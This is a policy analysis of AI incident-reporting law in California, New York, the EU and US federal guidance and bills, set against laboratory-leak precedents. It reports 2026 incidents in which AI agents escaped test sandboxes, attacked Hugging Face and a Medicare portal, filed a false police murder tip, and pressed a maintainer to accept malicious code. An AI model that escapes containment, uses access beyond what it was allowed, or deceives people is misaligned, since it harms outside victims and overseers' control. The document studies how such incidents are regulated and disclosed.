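| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Frontier AI developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services (for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police) | Yearly anonymous summary, from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
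| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Frontier AI developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services (24-hour notice as in California) | Yearly anonymous summary, from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
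| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal guidance, 16 October 2026 | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Control incident or near miss | None | Affected parties; centres at two federal agencies | Details from the developer, where appropriate | None |
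| Super Intelligence Force's demand, 9 October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still being designed | Not stated | None stated |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (a bill) | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days from discovery | Secretary of Commerce | Not stated | Not stated |

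### California and New York

Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they define a critical safety incident in the same words. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training sets inside it), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
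- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

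Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that can be reportable when nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and copies another company's files does not automatically qualify. The attack on Hugging Face would have been reportable only if OpenAI had concluded that its agents had deceived it in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The developer decides whether an event meets the description, just as institutions decide whether a laboratory accident is "significant" under the NIH Guidelines.

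The two laws differ mainly in their deadlines, which are 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed adopting California's 15 days and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely happened. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators insisted on 72 hours and a duty to report that begins with a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, kept both of the legislators' terms. In laboratory terms, New York's deadline runs from when an incident is suspected, while California's runs from when it is discovered.

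Neither law defines discovery, which matters because developers increasingly use AI models to read their transcripts. If a monitoring model flags an incident on Monday and no employee opens the flag until Friday, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on Friday. A developer could also avoid triggering the reporting deadline by not searching its old transcripts.

The penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no fine under either law for ignoring it. California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals what Texas A&M paid in 2008.

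Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests, so they could refuse a request like the one that exposed Texas A&M's infections. California will share the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the first yearly summary by 1 January 2027 and prohibits it from identifying the companies.

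Two other duties could bring a problem to light before it becomes a critical safety incident. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. A developer in California may choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state's office must agree to the change. California also protects employees who report serious concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. These protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

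### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

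The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report without "undue delay". A developer that signs it promises to send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's standard. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused.

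The European definition is broader than the American one because a single death or serious property damage can meet it. The definition still requires harm, and the Act exempts most research and testing on a model before its release in the EU. That exemption could have covered some of the 2026 incidents, including the one in May when OpenAI's agents reached the internet during a training run.

### What Washington asked for in October 2026

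President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. On 9 October, after Anthropic had reported the visa applications, the Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the damage. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Anadolu Agency and Axios, reports that the Force called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but that nobody specified how the government would check compliance or punish a company that stayed silent. No statute backs the demand, so it relies on political pressure. That pressure is considerable for companies that want government contracts, but it is hard to predict which incidents it will lead them to report.

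At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Two days later, Jay Clayton, the Force's head, said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to send Trump its recommendations.

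On 16 October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the definitions. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the agent's task or maintain human oversight. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

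These definitions include much of what the state laws leave out, because they don't require that anyone was hurt or that the developer was deceived. Hoefer points out that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. OpenAI's May episode, a near miss by laboratory standards, was therefore probably a full control incident. A near miss under the federal definition stops earlier, such as when an agent finds an open route out of its sandbox but is shut down before using it.

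The word "uninstructed" excludes some harmful events, such as those caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them. The guidance treats that agent as instructed. A developer needs this distinction to study why its models misbehave, but the owner of a damaged server does not. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, objects to the exclusion. The article also objects that the guidance is addressed to organisations that train or test agents, although none of the outside victims it lists was doing so at the time of the incidents. Mitiga has a commercial interest because it sells security to companies like those victims, but the article describes the guidance's audience accurately.

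The guidance's reporting practices are more helpful to victims. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and give the victims' security staff timelines and transcripts. After meeting any legal obligations, developers should voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. Where appropriate, they should also disclose incidents publicly as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. None of the practices sets a deadline in days.

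The agencies also ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and to have key facts checked by humans and by models from outside the model family that caused the incident. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts relied on Claude, so it would fall short of that advice unless another company's model also checked the results.

According to National Law Review, the October guidance is likely to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. California and New York also allow their agencies to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own reporting rules, if it is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard would break state law if it failed to meet that standard. The October guidance probably does not qualify, because it sets no deadline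 and reporting to the federal centres is voluntary.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main manual on responding to cyberattacks and may add a part on AI systems that cause harm through misuse or malfunction, even when nobody has attacked them.

### Bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). His announcement, printed in the Gladewater Mirror as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, lists events that developers would have to report even if nobody was harmed. They include a model trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, the theft of model weights, and evidence that a model can by itself speed up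 the development of more powerful AI. Developers could file a short first report within seven days and add details later. For the most serious incidents, the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours.

The bill had not become law by mid-September, according to CNA. Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as a possibility a month later.

Other proposals have since drawn more attention. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) describes Senate talks on a "duty of care", under which the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. In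 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents if they failed to take reasonable safeguards. MeriTalk's article on the bill, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, mentions no duty to report.

The duty-of-care proposal could weaken incident reporting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would override state AI laws, while Reuters reports more narrowly that it would stop states from enforcing laws on certain risks from AI models. If those risks included the ones that California and New York regulate, and Congress passed no reporting duty of its own, the United States would lose its only binding deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The bill may not become law. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate,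 which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules.

The threat of liability can also discourage candid reporting. Hoefer observes that an account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California and New York keep reports from the public but do not bar the Attorney General from using them against the company, whereas Canada's law limits the use of laboratories' reports in criminal trials. In National Law Review, a lawyer who advises on AI suggests running incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to keep them legally privileged. A company that does this might still report the event but withhold the analysis that other developers could learn from.

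### One false tip, rule by rule

At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene and asked the police to get in touch. Anthropic was using the model in an automated test. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had barred it from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal details and making "destructive" submissions, but had not forbidden it to submit forms in general.

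The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, stopped the test process and added a check for future tests. It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic published its report on 9 October. The police found no sign that anyone had entered their systems, but called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

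That complaint combines two delays, a detection delay of 72 days and a notification delay of nine. The publication delay was 11 days. The table shows what each rule would have required, assuming the New York law and the bill had been in force.

| Rule | Does the tip count? | Deadline if it did | Who would be told | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | 13 October | Office of Emergency Services | Only as part of a yearly summary |
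| New York | No | 1 October | Department of Financial Services | Only as part of a yearly summary |
| EU code of practice | Almost certainly not | 13 October | AI Office | Not routinely |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably not | 5 October | Secretary of Commerce | Not stated |
| Federal guidance | Arguably | None | Philadelphia police, then NIST and the NSA | If Anthropic chose to publish |
| Super Intelligence Force | Yes | At once | Federal officials | Not stated |

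The tip does not meet the definition of a reportable incident in California or New York, because it killed or injured nobody and caused no catastrophe. The model misled the police, but the law covers deception of the developer. Haiku 4.5 may also not be a frontier model in the legal sense. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) puts it in the company's "small, fast model class", which may fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold.

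The European rules would have come closer to applying if the tip had named a real person in an EU city and the police had arrested him. The arrest might have breached his fundamental rights, and the code's 15-day reporting deadline would then have started when Anthropic learned that its model was involved. Since the tip went to a spam folder, there was no serious incident. Under Moran's bill, the closest category is a model that evades human oversight, but Haiku seems to have been working within its instructions as written.

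The federal guidance is the hardest to apply. Anthropic had not forbidden form submissions, so the model broke an explicit rule only if a false murder tip counts as "destructive". But the definition includes implicit policies, and no developer running such a test would want its model to invent evidence in a murder case. Whether the act was "uninstructed" is also debatable, since Anthropic had asked the model to choose tasks and perform them. A spam filter stopped the tip, which weakens the case for calling the act "significant". It was probably a control incident. If it was not significant enough to be one, it was at least a near miss, because the tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person if it had reached them.

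A week before the guidance existed, Anthropic did roughly what it recommends by telling the police, informing the White House and publishing an account. If the police had wanted to invoke a legal deadline, they would have had a stronger complaint about the nine-day delay than about the 72-day delay, because no deadline in the table starts until someone notices the incident. The only part of these rules that might have shortened the 72-day delay is the federal monitoring practices, which are voluntary.

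If Anthropic had not reported the incident voluntarily, it would not have been disclosed under any of the binding rules, and the police would have had no reason to check their spam folder.

### When the developer is a state body

Several of the worst escapes came from government laboratories, so it matters whether reporting rules apply to governments that build AI. New York's law largely does not apply to them, because it covers a "person", defined as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research in the state, and universities doing academic research on AI.

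California's law has no such definition, but it excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. For example, a company might train a frontier model for the armed forces under a contract that forbids it to discuss incidents. If the model then escaped its controls and injured somebody, the contract could override the company's duty to tell the state.

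The EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a ministry that released a general-purpose model would have the same duties as a company, but the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The federal guidance could apply to a government agency as well as a company, but only as voluntary advice. The rules for American laboratories are stricter, since the select agent rules cover anyone who holds a listed microbe.

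A government body can also test a model that someone else made, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5. California law requires the developer to report critical safety incidents, whoever was running the model. A government tester that saw such an incident would have no duty to report it under that law, but it could use the form California provides for the public.

### When an incident crosses a border

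No treaty requires governments to report AI incidents to an international organisation, as the International Health Regulations do for some disease outbreaks. The EU's AI Office receives reports from companies in many countries, but only about models on the European market. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public database of AI incidents, but compiles it from news reports, so it covers only incidents that are already public.

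Incidents can cross borders, as when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal. California may pass incident reports to its legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but its law does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones, but the office is not required to share them. Under the federal guidance, developers should notify the owners of compromised systems, with no exception for owners abroad. Until Congress passes a law, whether an American developer warns a foreign hospital or ministry will depend mostly on that country's laws and the developer's conscience.

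The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents. The US government made it public on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, along with a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Their next exchange was due by November. The two governments do not appear to have published any terms covering what counts as an incident, how soon to report one or whether developers will take part.

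## How well does the laboratory precedent fit AI developers?

Commentators began comparing the Hugging Face attack to a laboratory leak the day after OpenAI admitted to it. A newsletter article of 22 July 2026, *OpenAI's Lab Leak*, made the comparison in its title but never mentioned microbes. It was mostly a chronology, but it reported Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network's argument that the government should be able to see the models developers use internally, since rules that apply only when a model is released would not have covered the model involved in this attack. In August IBTimes UK attributed the phrase "lab leak" to unnamed security researchers and suggested that agents are harder to contain than pathogens because they need only an open connection, not a host and time.

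By the end of August, Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, was using the comparison to argue for legislation. He wrote in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) that AI already had its own version of "lab leaks". He compared AI development to gain-of-function research, which can make microbes more dangerous, and asked for mandatory incident reporting and rules on systems that companies use only internally.

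Virologists have used the comparison differently. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, Rasmussen (2026) retold the year's AI incidents as a story about viruses leaking from "Lab 1" and "Lab 2" to argue that governments and institutions regulate virology closely but leave AI developers to regulate themselves. According to Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, she had already accused AI companies of warning about imaginary bioweapons to avoid scrutiny of their own products. Wain-Hobson took nearly the opposite view in *Anthropic Park 2*, crediting Anthropic with exposing risky virus research by its users and criticising academics for playing it down. Borelli thinks oversight of virology failed and Rasmussen thinks it works, but both want outsiders to check on AI developers.

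Some critics reject the idea of an escape altogether. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She said the system was doing its assigned task with a faulty reward function, and people were mistaking this for autonomy. The Dossier's *The New 'Rogue AI' Panic Doesn't Hold Up To Scrutiny* blames human error for five incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which it traces to one contractor, Irregular, whose test environments were wrongly connected to the internet. The article leaves out the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get out.

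These are good objections to the word "rogue", but they do little to weaken the laboratory comparison. Lanzhou's factory used expired disinfectant, and the Beijing institute never tested its method of killing the virus. Both incidents resulted from human error rather than any intent on the microbes' part, and nobody thinks that made disclosure unnecessary. The comparison is weaker on prevention, because a microbe does not look for a way out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect more incidents like the Hugging Face one as agents become more capable, even with better security controls.

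An older forum post about catastrophic risk in general, *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, argued that the differences between the two fields are more compelling than the similarities. The differences that matter for disclosure are what evidence an accident leaves, who notices it, whether the harm spreads, how often accidents happen, and why the operator might keep quiet.

### Evidence and attribution

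Outsiders can identify an escaped microbe from a patient. A scientist at another institution matched Janet Parker's virus to the Abid strain by comparing it with known strains. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face could not tell from its logs which model had attacked it. The model ran on OpenAI's computers and only its actions reached Hugging Face, so OpenAI had to identify it.

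In other ways logs are better evidence than blood samples. They record what an agent did and when, and a developer's transcripts also include the model's written reasoning. Experts still disagree about how smallpox virus got from one floor to the next in Birmingham, whereas Anthropic could reconstruct a January break-in months later, but only because it had kept the files. In Sverdlovsk the pathologists' notes survived the KGB's seizure of the hospital records. If a developer deletes its transcripts and the victim never noticed the intrusion, there may be no other evidence.

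### Who would find an AI incident?

Most of the laboratory-acquired SARS infections of 2003 and 2004 came to light in hospitals, because sick people seek treatment whether or not they suspect their laboratory. The owner of a hacked server, however, may not notice the intrusion. The newsletter essay *The Courtesy Regime* argues that the public knows about AI containment failures only because someone volunteered the information. This is true of the serious failures, though independent researchers have found a few lesser ones.

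Hospitals do not detect laboratory infections very reliably either, as Beijing showed, and they identified SARS fastest when staff asked patients about their work. It might similarly help if national cybersecurity centres and the firms that investigate intrusions routinely asked whether an AI agent was responsible, and if each developer had a named contact who had to check. A British bill that the House of Lords was due to examine from September 2026 would require data centres and some technology suppliers to report incidents, with a first deadline of 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK. That would give the government reports that do not depend on the developer. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had earlier urged the government to set up incident reporting so that it would not learn about new AI harms from the news.

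Victims cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so developers would still have to search their own records. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents work too fast and do too much for humans to supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He also asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

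### Does the harm spread by itself?

OpenAI could stop its agents by ending their test runs, and began to do so on 19 July. Nobody could stop the virus that the Beijing intern carried home to Anhui by train in the same way. IBTimes UK's claim that agents are harder to contain than pathogens is right about speed but leaves out this difference.

Some harm can still outlast the run. A stolen password works until somebody changes it. Anthropic's model published a harmful software package that ran on other people's computers, and stopping the model would not have removed it. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent used invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A human reviewer refused, but if the reviewer had accepted it, the code could have reached everyone who installed the project, long after the test ended. The most worrying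 case would be a model that copied its own weights to outside computers and kept running there, beyond its developer's control. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 do not seem to include such a case.

Disclosure matters even when a harm is not contagious. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, but the false story blaming meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak still misdirected treatment. Similarly, the owner of a compromised server needs to know about the breach in order to change passwords and repair the weakness. The flaw in Australia's Medicare portal was apparently still there when staff checked it in September, almost three months after OpenAI's agent had used it, and any other attacker could have found it in the meantime.

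### Rare accidents and frequent ones

Blacksell and colleagues found 16 laboratory escapes in 22 years, but AI developers run so many agents that even a very small failure rate produces regular incidents. The Dossier treats Anthropic's three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, about one in 47,000, as a sign that the alarm is excessive. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents went outside their remit on the open internet in 10 of 122 runs, about one in 12. The two rates are not comparable, because the institute counted lesser misbehaviour and deliberately gave its agents internet access, and neither rate applies to ordinary use.

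If the institute's rate held for 10,000 similar tests, there would be about 820 events, three times the number of releases that American laboratories reported under the select agent rules in 2024. Requiring a separate report on each would probably overwhelm a small government office. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests periodic reports for most events and rapid notice for the few that need an emergency response. Frequent minor events are also useful because an AI regulator could see a pattern in them within weeks, whereas a laboratory regulator may wait years to see the same failure twice.

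### Reasons for secrecy

Sverdlovsk was a military secret, and the Beijing institute had a scientific reputation to protect. AI developers have trade secrets and investors to protect, but they also have a real security reason for secrecy, since other attackers can learn how to exploit an unrepaired flaw from a full account of it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* states the industry's position that information should reach "the right sets of actors", which could mean a regulator and a few competitors but not the public. The security reason mostly expires once the flaw is repaired, so it justifies only a delay. Trade secrets last longer, though a company can usually describe what an agent did to a victim without revealing how it trained the model.

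An AI company may also gain from a disclosure, which no laboratory did, because a model that can break out of a sandbox is evidently capable. The Dossier reports that Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, called the run of incidents "marketing theatre". Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought the companies' announcement seemed to blame the model.

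The marketing theory does not explain why OpenAI told Australia so late, or why the disclosures led to lawsuits and Senate hearings. A milder version of it is more plausible, in which a company that has to disclose an incident would rather talk about how capable its model is than about who missed the warnings. In its first statement, OpenAI called the attack unprecedented and did not mention what its staff had seen in May. Taiwan's officials similarly focused on the officer's carelessness, while WHO's investigators asked why nobody had been monitoring his health.

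### What GovAI proposes

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, addressed several of these differences in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara dated 18 September 2026. The brief examines whether US state and EU reporting rules would have led to a report, an independent investigation and lessons for other developers after the summer's incidents. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet their threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons.

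Kara makes seven recommendations, and laboratories have some experience with each.

| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest laboratory experience |
|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | Britain requires reports of accidents that could have released a dangerous microbe |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | US select agent rules cover anyone who holds a listed microbe |
| Require independent investigation of serious events | Singapore's panel, with four foreign experts, reported within 15 days |
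| Make agents easier to attribute | Genetic comparison linked the Singapore student to his laboratory's strain |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Singapore's institute could not show whether live SARS virus had been in the room |
| Pilot safe harbours, meaning legal protection for candid, early reports | Canada limits the use of reports in criminal trials |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Ministry inspectors reportedly found faults in Beijing in February 2004, and the institute did not properly fix them |

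Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar diagnosis in July. They point out that under the state laws a company must decide whether its model used deception and raised catastrophic risk before it has to report, although reports are meant to help establish that. They would require companies to report events likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. This would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but "unexpected" is a vague test, and the developer would be the first to apply it. Near misses are easier to define if the rule lists them, for example any unauthorised connection from a sandbox to the internet.

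The academic paper *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) shows why the second recommendation matters. It grouped frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biology, and called for mandatory reporting after a model is deployed. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing, so a regime limited to deployed models would have missed them.

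### What copying the laboratories would cost

**Recording incidents that hurt no one** is easy for an AI developer because its systems can log every action automatically. The record doesn't depend on staff writing the incident down, which the Birmingham staff failed to do with the dropped tray in 1977. The harder part is reading the logs, a job that Anthropic gave largely to Claude. People could check a random sample, which would take some skilled staff time. Regulators would also have to set a minimum level of monitoring. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess its risks less thoroughly if its duty to report depends on its own assessment.

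**Notifying changes after approval** is harder to apply to AI developers. Britain's health department had approved Bedson's laboratory, though he never told it about the extra strains and staff. No American agency approves a developer's test environment. Developers also change their experiments constantly, so a duty to report every change would be unworkable. A narrower duty could cover changes that remove a barrier, such as connecting a test to the internet or switching off safeguards on an unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off its cyber safeguards before the Hugging Face attack. Large developers could include such changes in the internal-use summaries they already send to California, with little extra work.

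**Outside investigators** would be harder to arrange. They need access to the model, the transcripts and the staff, and few people are both qualified and independent of the industry. Laboratory inquiries show that it matters a great deal who appoints the investigators. Singapore's health ministry chose the panel that examined another ministry's institute, while OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research and set limits on their work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. A permanent agency would be slow to set up, but it could demand documents that invited investigators cannot.

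GovAI's seven recommendations do not include a fixed date for publication, and laboratory history suggests that they should. The Birmingham inquiry's report took 700 days to be officially published, largely because a prosecution was pending. A deadline would force some companies to publish before they understood what had happened, as OpenAI did when it first explained its agents' motive. Requiring a short factual notice by a set date, with the analysis to follow, would limit that problem. The regulator could allow more time while a flaw remained unfixed, but it would need to set a new date each time to keep delays from becoming routine.

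**Protection for those who report** costs little to administer. Workers need some protection against dismissal and a way to report that bypasses their manager. The American select agent hotlines together received one report in 2024, so providing a way to report may not be enough to get workers to use it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers whether reports should go to a regulator or to an agency without regulatory powers. Staff may be more willing to report to an agency that cannot punish their employer, but that agency would have to persuade someone else to act. Protecting the company is more controversial, because the people it harmed may bear the losses.

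### Candid reports and liability

GovAI's safe harbours would go against the mood in Congress. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack. The group alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer-access law. It seeks no damages, only a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

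The first argument for liability is that victims need compensation. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test but still had to repair its systems and hire forensic specialists. If the law exempts a developer from liability for filing a report, an outsider pays for the developer's mistake. Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, whereas a reporting duty takes effect only after one has happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework in which a federal evaluator could test models before release but could not block them. It identified liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop that would give the framework's other duties force. GovAI proposes only a pilot for candid, early reporting, so the two positions are closer than they first appear, but a broad immunity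 would remove that backstop.

The best argument on the other side is that victims cannot use a right to sue if they do not know that anyone harmed them. The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins, and learned of them because the company searched its transcripts and told them. If every such search produces evidence for a lawsuit, a company's lawyers have good reason to recommend a narrower search and fewer written conclusions. That would also harm people other than the victims. Kolt and Brass argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that reporting safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society would help developers manage risks and policymakers design better-targeted rules. Arnold and Llerena point to another deterrent, which is that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

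Laboratory evidence does not settle the dispute. The Taiwanese officer hid his illness partly out of fear, but the University of North Carolina kept filing reports even though anyone could have requested them. Trainee surgeons most often said they had not reported needle injuries because they lacked time, a problem legal protection would not have solved. The Birmingham prosecution is the clearest example of a legal case obstructing disclosure.

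Canada's law suggests a compromise. It limits the use of reports in criminal trials but not of other evidence about the event. Under a similar rule for AI, a victim could sue using the original logs, but the company's analysis of its own failures could not be used in court. This works only if the developer has to keep the logs, so GovAI's sixth recommendation depends on its fifth. Otherwise a company could report everything damaging, delete the transcripts and leave the victim with no evidence to use.

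Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes another option, a no-fault scheme that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Victims would no longer need the developer's report to prove negligence. Developers would be the most obvious source of funding. If they all paid the same amount, careless developers would have little reason to improve, and if payments rose with the number of reported incidents, developers could again save money by not reporting.

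Any protection could also depend on speed. Suppose it applied only if a developer warned the victim within a week of discovering the incident. Anthropic would have been protected for the break-ins it found in July, at least for the two victims it reached, but not for the false murder tip, which it took nine days to report. OpenAI would not have been protected for the Medicare breach, because it took at least 29 days to write to Australia.
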